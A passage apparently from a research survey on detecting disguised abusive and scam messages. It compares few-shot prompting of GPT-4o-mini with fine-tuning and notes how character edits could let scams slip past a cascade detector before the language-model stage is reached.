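Larger models also have problems with disguised text. In the Chinese abuse test described earlier, GPT-4o-mini caught many more disguised posts once it had a few examples in the prompt, with far fewer false alarms than after fine-tuning. Prompt examples are a low-effort counterpart to augmentation, and an operator can replace them the same day a new spelling appears. However, these models all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of 2026 can do. A fair comparison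 would give a current model and a small retrained filter the same edited examples, then test both on clean and edited messages from each class.

The cost of running a language model remains an obstacle for services that handle large volumes of mail. Chang and colleagues' scam detector reduced this cost by using the language model only when four simpler classifiers disagreed. Character edits could undermine this arrangement, because a scam edited so that all four classifiers miss it would never reach the language model.
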